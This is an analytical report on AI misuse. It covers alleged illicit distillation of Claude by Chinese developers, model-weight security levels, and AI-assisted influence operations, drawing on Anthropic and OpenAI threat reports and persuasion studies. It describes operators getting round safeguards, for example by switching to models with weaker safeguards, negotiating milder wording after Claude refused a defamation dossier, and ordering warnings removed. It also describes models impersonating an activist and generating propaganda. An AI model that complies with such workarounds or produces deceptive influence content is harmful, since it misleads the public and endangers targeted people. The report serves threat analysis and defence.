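AI developers buy saved conversations because they can use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student so that it becomes more likely to produce the same text. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises

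−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises that probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1.

A developer distilling its own model can also copy the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens, which provides more information per answer. Outsiders usually see only the finished text. They particularly want the reasoning the teacher writes before its final answer, because a student can learn from it how to approach new problems. Many developers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning.

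Distillation is a standard way to make a small, cheap model from a large one. It is legitimate when a developer uses its own model or has the owner's permission. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation.

### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had identified distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. It published counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those counts, taking "between May and July" to mean all 92 days.

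| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Anthropic's main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and used it to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Secretly answered customers with Claude and saved some exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers who used outside coding tools |
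| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers a shorter period, and its daily average was more than three times as high. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

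The counts also don't equal the number of new training examples, because most of Zhipu's exchanges in one ten-day period were for cleaning material it had already collected. Anthropic gives no counts for the other two companies, but says that SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect its own.

Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. As in the hacking cases, Anthropic can tell from its logs what someone asked Claude to do more reliably than who was asking. It may also be unable to tell from them whether the answers were used to train a particular model. Neither Anthropic's report nor The Next Web's account of it includes a reply from the accused companies. The Next Web does mention a US intelligence advisory that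 named six Chinese firms, and says that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

Even less is known about how much the student models gained. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could produce significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Measuring the effect on Qwen would require training otherwise identical versions with and without Claude's answers. Student models that are only slightly behind may gain the most, as in East German industry.

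Anthropic also warns that its safeguards don't transfer to models distilled from its own. In its research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train them contained little about those subjects.

Protecting one model better can divert a campaign to others. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban all the accounts together.

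#### Customers' secrets

The alleged rerouting also exposed confidential information that nobody had set out to steal. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One of them, an engineer building a system for a major Chinese state-owned enterprise, revealed internal code and working credentials from several large companies. DeepSeek relayed the plans for another Chinese company's flagship AI programme and credentials for a Russian government database.

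These secrets reached an American company because the customers trusted a Chinese one. The same could happen in the other direction. Some of Xiaomi's traffic came through services popular with US and European users, although Anthropic has no indication that it exposed Americans' data. A company that checks only a model's name may not know who receives its documents.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

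Whether distillation counts as theft depends partly on what the copying developer takes. Ordinary answers are hard to call trade secrets because AI developers sell them to the public. Claude's hidden reasoning is easier to call a trade secret because Anthropic tries to keep it from users. Even if it is one, copying it out of commercial rivalry alone wouldn't be economic espionage.

Breach of contract is easier to argue, since the leading US developers' terms prohibit customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. But the developer may have trouble enforcing those terms. The account holder is often a reseller using a false identity, and the company that trains on the answers may never have agreed to the terms. Even a successful lawsuit in the United States might achieve little against a company with no assets there.

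The argument for treating distillation as ordinary competition is that companies often buy a rival's product to learn how it works. US trade-secret law allows such reverse engineering if the company obtained the product lawfully. US developers also trained their own models on large amounts of text without asking its writers, which makes their objections to distillation seem inconsistent.

These points are a partial defense for a developer that openly buys a rival's answers, but not for one that uses stolen payment cards or opens thousands of accounts under false names. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its complaint about fraud is stronger than any claim that Claude's ordinary answers are stolen property.

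### Theft of model weights

Distillation gives a rival an imitation of the model, but someone who steals the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) gets the model itself. With enough computing power, the thief can run it without the developer's supervision and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it.

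| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in standard operations | A hundred people for a year, $10 million |
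| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | A thousand people for several years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to its story carried by the Jerusalem Post. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a laboratory at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below level 3, which would be worse than "at or just below" because some criminal groups might also succeed. The Reuters story describes no theft of weights.

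Agents may make these levels outdated. RAND defined them partly by how many people and how much money an attacker needs, and agents reduce both. If ten people with agents could do the work of a hundred without them, criminals might attack a level 3 laboratory in ways that RAND expected only from states. The Zero Energy results suggest that this is possible, although the simulated company had nobody responding to alarms.

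Model weights are harder to copy unnoticed than most secrets because the files are so large. For example, if a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) to 10 million bits per second, copying the file takes more than nine days, which gives defenders time to notice. The same limit does almost nothing to protect a ten-page description of how to train the next model, which an office agent with access to the research team's files could send in a single email.

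## How agents run influence operations

An influence operation needs an audience, so it hides who is sending the message, whereas an agent that steals a design has to hide its work. Success is also harder to measure quickly than in an intrusion, because an agent that publishes a thousand posts can count the replies but can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic has described nine influence operations that used its Claude models, and agents were much more useful at some stages than at others.

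### The stages of an operation

Before language models, automated accounts mostly repeated text that people had written and scheduled. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual tactics: posting in unison, flooding a hashtag, and re-sharing one another's posts so the platform recommends them to more people.

An operation starts with a doctrine, which sets out its aims, main claims and the rules its writers must follow. Older automated accounts had no part in this step, but an agent can draft the doctrine and load it at the start of every session, so that people who have never met keep their messages consistent. Operators at three Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and timetables for amplifying posts. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

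The planners then choose an audience. An agent can sort people by what they post before a campaign targets them, whereas older automated accounts reached whoever followed them or searched for their hashtags. In a case that Anthropic classes as surveillance, an operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The operator was also preparing more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently for later use. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifications were right, and errors would send a campaign's messages to the wrong people.

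The operation next needs personas, the invented or impersonated identities under which its messages appear. An agent can give a persona a biography, keep its opinions consistent and answer people who write to it. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes seven invented journalists whom Iranian operators used to offer articles to editors. The operators used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and prepare the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

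Agents probably save the most labour in producing content. They can write the same message in many voices and languages, so an operation's accounts no longer expose themselves by posting identical text. A Kenyan operator supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from citizens. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings.

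Agents help less with distribution. They can write software that logs into accounts and posts, which China-linked users asked ChatGPT to do, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). But they can't easily supply accounts that people already follow. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. A user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

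The last stage is monitoring and revision. Older systems counted likes and shares, and people decided what to change. An agent could read the replies, work out which version of a message did best and use it to write the next batch, though the published cases contain little evidence of this. Operators more often used models to report to their superiors or to manage staff. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who produced content for a local radio station, had Claude score employees' articles by political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss.

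### The argument about malicious swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that agents could take over all these stages at once. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps persistent identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
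- works with minimal human oversight;
- can operate across platforms.

A swarm would meet all five of these conditions, while a network of automated accounts that reposts a slogan on a schedule meets perhaps two. Schroeder and colleagues think meeting all five could let a swarm achieve its effects faster and more cheaply than human-run operations can.

They list five capabilities that would make this possible. One person could direct thousands of personas that adjust to local conditions and periodically synchronise with a central system. The agents could map social networks and join the communities most open to their message. They could imitate people well enough to evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour. They could test huge numbers of small variations and spread the ones that work. Because they never need to stop, they could stay in a community for years and slowly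 change how its members talk.

Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting harms "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. Most were forecasts when they wrote.

| Predicted harm | How a swarm would cause it | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Personas in many communities appear to reach the same view independently | Forecast, though simple networks of automated accounts already faked agreement |
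| Separate realities | Each community gets false content that fits its language and fears | Forecast |
| Contaminated AI models | Mass-produced pages enter the data on which developers train models | Probably under way, judging by the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites |
| Harassment | Thousands of personas attack a critic and adapt to the replies | Forecast |
| Withdrawal from public debate | People stop trusting strangers online and move to private groups | The move had begun; a swarm's contribution was a forecast |
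| Attention for the already famous | Users and ranking software fall back on follower counts and verification badges | Forecast |
| Manipulated turnout | Agents learn which messages make particular voters act or stay at home | Forecast |
| Damaged institutions | Coordinated doubts about courts and election bodies make emergency measures acceptable | Forecast, described as an extreme case |

False consensus is the best-explained of these harms. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable if those others made up their minds separately. A crowd's average judgement becomes more accurate as the crowd grows, but much less so if its members copy one another. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the crowd is worth only

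n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine. A hundred accounts that express one operator's view have a correlation of 1 and are worth a single person, but a reader who takes them for strangers will count them as a hundred.

It is less certain that reliance on human labour limited the effect of earlier propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They use it to illustrate the limits of human-run operations, which AI could help overcome. A sceptic could argue from the same figures that more posts would mostly have reached the same small group.

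They also consider whether well-meaning groups could respond with their own swarms. They doubt it, because platforms tend to reward outrage and honest groups can't use deception or impersonation. But they expect platforms to intervene before fake users drive away real ones, although perhaps only enough to protect their revenue.

In October 2026, some of the same researchers reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). The paper distinguishes AI-assisted writing and centrally managed personas from campaigns in which many agents adapt and divide the work among themselves. The researchers consider swarms that revise their own goals still speculative. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility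 and access to platforms while models supply volume and translation.

### A simulated campaign

Orlando and colleagues tested whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them, which is one part of the swarm argument. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a new hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

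The agents could post, comment, re-share and follow one another over 50 rounds. The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times:

- *Common goal.* The operators knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
- *Known teammates.* Each operator also received the names of the other nine.
- *Collective decisions.* Every five rounds, the operators also reviewed their results and proposed tactics. A separate agent then combined the proposals into a ranked list for everyone to follow.

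Orlando and colleagues measured how closely the operators worked together and how the ordinary users responded.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of the operators' network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
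| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten operators can form 90 one-way links by commenting on or re-sharing one another's posts, so the increase from 0.74 to 0.89 means going from about 67 links to about 80. On most measures of coordination, knowing teammates' names had much of the effect of holding meetings, and sometimes all of it. In their logs, operators gave reasons such as wanting to support a teammate's message or repeat one that had already done well.

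Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without a central plan once they know who their allies are. They write in the main text that no condition included explicit guidance on coordination, but in the appendix they describe the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". This inconsistency weakens their evidence, because some of the difference between the first two conditions may come from those instructions rather than from the teammates' names.

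The operators were also less well disguised than the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues fear. Their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users, which had a similarity score of 0.61 to 0.63. The operators' posts also became slightly more alike as coordination increased. Ordinary users' overlap in re-shared posts was only 0.11. Detectors already look for such differences. A more capable model told to vary its writing might disguise itself better, but this experiment didn't test that.

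The results for the audience are the least informative. Operators made up a fifth of the population, whereas a real campaign's accounts are a tiny fraction of a platform's users. Each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round in a network of only 50 accounts, so ordinary users could hardly avoid the campaign. Real users also have jobs, friends and other things to read. A random draw determined which kinds of action an agent took, and the model supplied the content. The simulated users ran on the same model that wrote the propaganda, and shared habits of language may have made them receptive to it. Orlando and colleagues also point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with the campaign.

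The paper acknowledges that the experiment was small and used one model, one hashtag and few repetitions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that language models can amplify one another with little direction, but it can't show how many real people a group of them would reach or persuade.

### Four documented operations

The following four cases come from Anthropic, which could see in detail how each campaign was prepared but needed outside sources to follow the content after publication.

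#### GTG-54002, a network of false news sites

The GTG-54002 network ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, each with its own X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared their stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Anthropic believes the agency worked for paying customers but could not identify them.

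Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from legitimate journalism. It could slant one source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add a political angle to a story that had none, or move a story to an unrelated country and drop its original context. Every answer had to follow a fixed format so that software could publish the article without further editing.

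Only 318 articles, under 4% of the total, concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, although Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the country and its conflict with Rwanda. Congolese personas dominated the network's early followers and its Congo account became the most shared, which is stronger evidence of a customer's interest.

Automation also helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes, with only the tone adjusted for each region. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators link them all to one operator.

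#### GTG-84005, an election platform for sale

GTG-84005 used Claude Code to build a commercial product for manipulating elections. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, which presented the product as a defence against disinformation. It mainly targeted Malaysia, where it used census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to race, religion and royalty.

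The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and prepared new ones to look authentic before using them. It also ran a fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, which used a model to rewrite real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming their source. Another part of the system produced dossiers with made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

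The profiling was much more detailed than 1,000 accounts could make use of, since spreading them evenly would give each constituency only four or five. The accounts seem to have been used mainly to inflate numbers. A customer could choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, which came from the seller's own software, and the seller had an obvious reason to show its customers large numbers.

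Claude refused some of the work, including after it identified a dossier as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued building.

#### GTG-84002, a campaign with a standing doctrine

GTG-84002 was a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One person ran it through a Claude-based persona called Deadshot on a private platform. A doctrine file gave the persona the same mission across hundreds of sessions.

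The operator managed five lines of work in parallel:

- a paid network of about 300 fake influencer accounts;
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written for the campaign;
- testimony for two named speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, which was meant to sound like independent local evidence and never mentioned the UAE;
- personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists;
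- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Only the influencer network resembles older automated propaganda. The other four lines of work target small groups of influential people, for whom one convincing document may matter more than thousands of posts. Anthropic's overview says the UN testimony was delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says Anthropic can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

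#### GTG-84006, an impersonated activist

GTG-84006 targeted Iranians at home and abroad. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to the group's political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media.

The operators used a shared agent platform called Viktor, built on Claude. Each workspace had memory files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, which the operators added to over time. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing every session.

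The operation also copied the Telegram account of a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, was told it was now this man, and held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise the account was AI-assisted. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected data from over 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. These files could endanger the people in them if Iran's security services obtained a copy, whether or not the propaganda persuaded anyone.

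The impersonation is the biggest advance over older automation in the four cases. A scripted account can't hold a political conversation in a particular activist's voice, and a human impersonator would have needed a long time to study his posts. But each conversation also depended on trust that the activist had built himself.

### What people kept for themselves

None of the four operations meets the whole definition of a malicious swarm.

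| Part of the definition | GTG-54002 | GTG-84005 | GTG-84002 | GTG-84006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Invented journalists; no agent memory reported | Managed accounts; no agent memory reported | Doctrine file and a lasting persona | Memory files and a copied activist |
| Coordination with varied content | Same stories in different tones | Central control of accounts | Coordinated posts, some nearly identical | Shared rules, content adjusted to audiences |
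| Real-time adaptation | None reported | Tracking of views; no automatic revision reported | None reported | Live replies to contacts |
| Minimal oversight | In writing and publishing | No; customers and operators set the targets | No; one person managed all five lines | In some sessions, but a committee approved work |
| Several platforms | Websites and X | X, a news site and YouTube | Several social networks | Telegram, Instagram, X and broadcasting |

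Real-time adaptation is the biggest gap. GTG-84006 replied to individuals as their messages arrived, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of the four operations automatically revised its campaign in response to public reaction. An operator could have done this with software that Anthropic never saw.

An operation can also run with little supervision without being a swarm. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a network supporting the Awami League, which was out of power, using a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software queued the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The network needed little human attention, but videos scheduled that far ahead couldn't respond to recent comments.

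In all these cases, the human operators or their customers chose the side to support, the opponents to attack and the main claims. In the Kenyan case, the operator had settled the political message before using Claude. GTG-84006 had the most formal supervision, with correctors who reported to managers as well as the approving committee.

People also supplied money and relationships. GTG-84002 needed human speakers to deliver its testimony, and the operation in the Central African Republic needed a radio station. When a model refused a request, a person found another way. For example, when Claude wouldn't name real individuals as militants in the Central African operation, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

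OpenAI's cases involve even more human labour. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the user's reports that the wider programme had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran Chinese models on its own computers.

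A Russian operation in Latin America hired local people to do research for a fake research centre. They apparently worked in good faith and didn't know who employed them. They seem to have written much of what the centre published themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and audio scripts. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators also used it to update their bosses. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found that this operation and the Iranian one with the invented journalists "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier.

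Russian ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a similar reliance on borrowed credibility, noting that the institute's website lists UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies. The analysis describes the institute's reach as modest but its infrastructure as substantial, with supposed expert affiliates and research papers.

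In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that it had seen no breakthrough capabilities among groups running influence operations. By May, it described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models, but this covered hostile groups in general, including hackers.

The lack of a documented swarm is only moderately reassuring, because developers see only the operations that use their own models. Schroeder and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts for different personas. Nobody has yet tested these models in a coordinated real campaign. The first evidence of such a campaign would have to come from the platforms where the personas posted.

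## What AI-run influence operations achieve

An influence operation has four distinct outcomes: how much content it produces, how many people it reaches, how much it changes their beliefs and how much it changes their behaviour. Suppose an operation publishes 10,000 posts about a referendum and 200,000 real people see them. If 1% of those people change their minds and half of that 1% vote differently as a result, the operation has changed 1,000 votes. If only 2,000 people see the posts and the same proportions apply, it has changed ten.

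Agents clearly increase volume. Investigators can estimate the reach of real operations, but nearly all the evidence on beliefs and behaviour comes from experiments.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a live operation usually can't measure its effect on beliefs. They would need opinion surveys from before it started and a way to separate its influence from everything else in the news. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes measuring how far the content spreads beyond the community where operators first planted it. Spread is easier to observe, and an operation can't change a community's views without reaching it.

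| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose accounts reacted only to one another |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
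| Four | Mainstream media | A Los Angeles Times article that included tweets from two Russian fake accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | Donald Trump's repetition in 2016 of a false claim about Google that Russian state media had promoted |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails, which led the party's chair to resign |

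Operations can move up and down the scale. Few stay in Category Three for long, because journalists tend to notice a story that has spread so widely.

Nimmo warns that the scale estimates potential impact, which may differ from actual impact. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was hurt. The high rating would have been useful to someone who discovered the plan beforehand, but it overstates the operation's actual impact.

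### Anthropic's nine cases on the scale

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and gave no category for the ninth.

| Operation | Category | Spread that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (GTG-54004) | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| False local news sites (GTG-54002) | Two | The network's own sites and X accounts |
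| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | Two | Several platforms, but no authentic communities |
| Impersonated Iranian activist (GTG-84006) | Two | The opposition group's own media and accounts |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies (GTG-34001) | Three | Sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (GTG-84002) | Three | Several social networks |
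| Central African radio (GTG-04001) | Four | Daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian state-media desks (GTG-24015) | None given | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |

Two of the Category Three ratings look too high. Nimmo reserves that category for content that reaches new communities on several platforms. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached an audience beyond the accounts that showed them, and it justifies the rating of the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood only by the number of platforms. Both cases fit Nimmo's definition of Category Two better.

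Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because the company stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The ratings therefore don't show how far those operations might have spread.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that need wide exposure, but not for those that don't. For example, the impersonation of the Iranian activist and the testimony for the UN Human Rights Council could both succeed and still fall in a low category. The paper proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations with AI, integration into communities and the information inside models.

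### The reach of Russian state media

The operations with the widest authentic reach distributed their content through state media. In GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude every day to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator had Claude work pro-Russian and anti-French arguments into stories and remove signs that a model had written them, so most of the content looked like the work of local journalists.

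The operation also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Anthropic links the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner and reportedly came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. Anthropic does not estimate how many people listened.

GTG-24015 consisted of four accounts whose users worked for Russian state media or supplied it with content. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The same person promoted invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025. Several outlets then carried the same story, as if each had confirmed it independently. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Latin America,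 and an employee of a state-owned outlet produced headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material. One Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and at least one piece of broadcast copy went on air. The company doesn't know what share of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

The outlets had their audiences before they used Claude, and would presumably have broadcast similar messages without it. Claude's contribution was to let each user produce far more than one person normally would. Because the audiences already existed, the Category Four rating of GTG-04001 is little evidence of AI's effect. A station that Wagner created was part of the operation from the start, so the local news outlets that carried its material are better evidence of breakout.

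### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a site whose operators switched to AI partway through a campaign. DC Weekly posed as an American news site with invented journalists, but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from a few partisan sites with minor changes. From 20 September, its operators used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, to fit a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the copying stopped and some articles still contained the model's notes to the operators.

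The analysis covered 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period beforehand. Output had fallen in the two months just before the switch, so including those months would have made the increase look larger.

Articles about guns, crime and international news also became more common, and the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. A measure of topic diversity within each article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were still persuasive, and readers did not find the site less credible.

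The study is good evidence that AI raised volume without an obvious loss of quality, although other changes at the site may have contributed. It is much weaker evidence about reach. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story, which would put the operation in Category Five. But the invented stories were few and carefully crafted. The thousands of rewritten articles mainly made the site look genuine.

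### Persuasion experiments

Researchers usually test whether AI changes beliefs by asking people for their opinion, having a model argue with them and then asking again. A control group talks to a model about an unrelated topic.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the candidate moved the most. David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. On a Massachusetts proposal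 to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points, probably because fewer people had settled views.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three larger experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for an average of nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

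The researchers also compared ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Additional effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
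| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.4 |

A small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o when a second model chose which of its replies to use. An operator may therefore not need a leading developer's model, which comes with safeguards and monitoring.

Tailoring helped so little that the detailed voter profiles in the Malaysian operation may have been worth less than its sellers implied. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. It found no clear advantage for interaction either, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a short text the model had written. Most influence operations mainly publish posts and articles, so if conversation does matter, they can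 expect smaller effects than these experiments measured.

### Persuasion and accuracy

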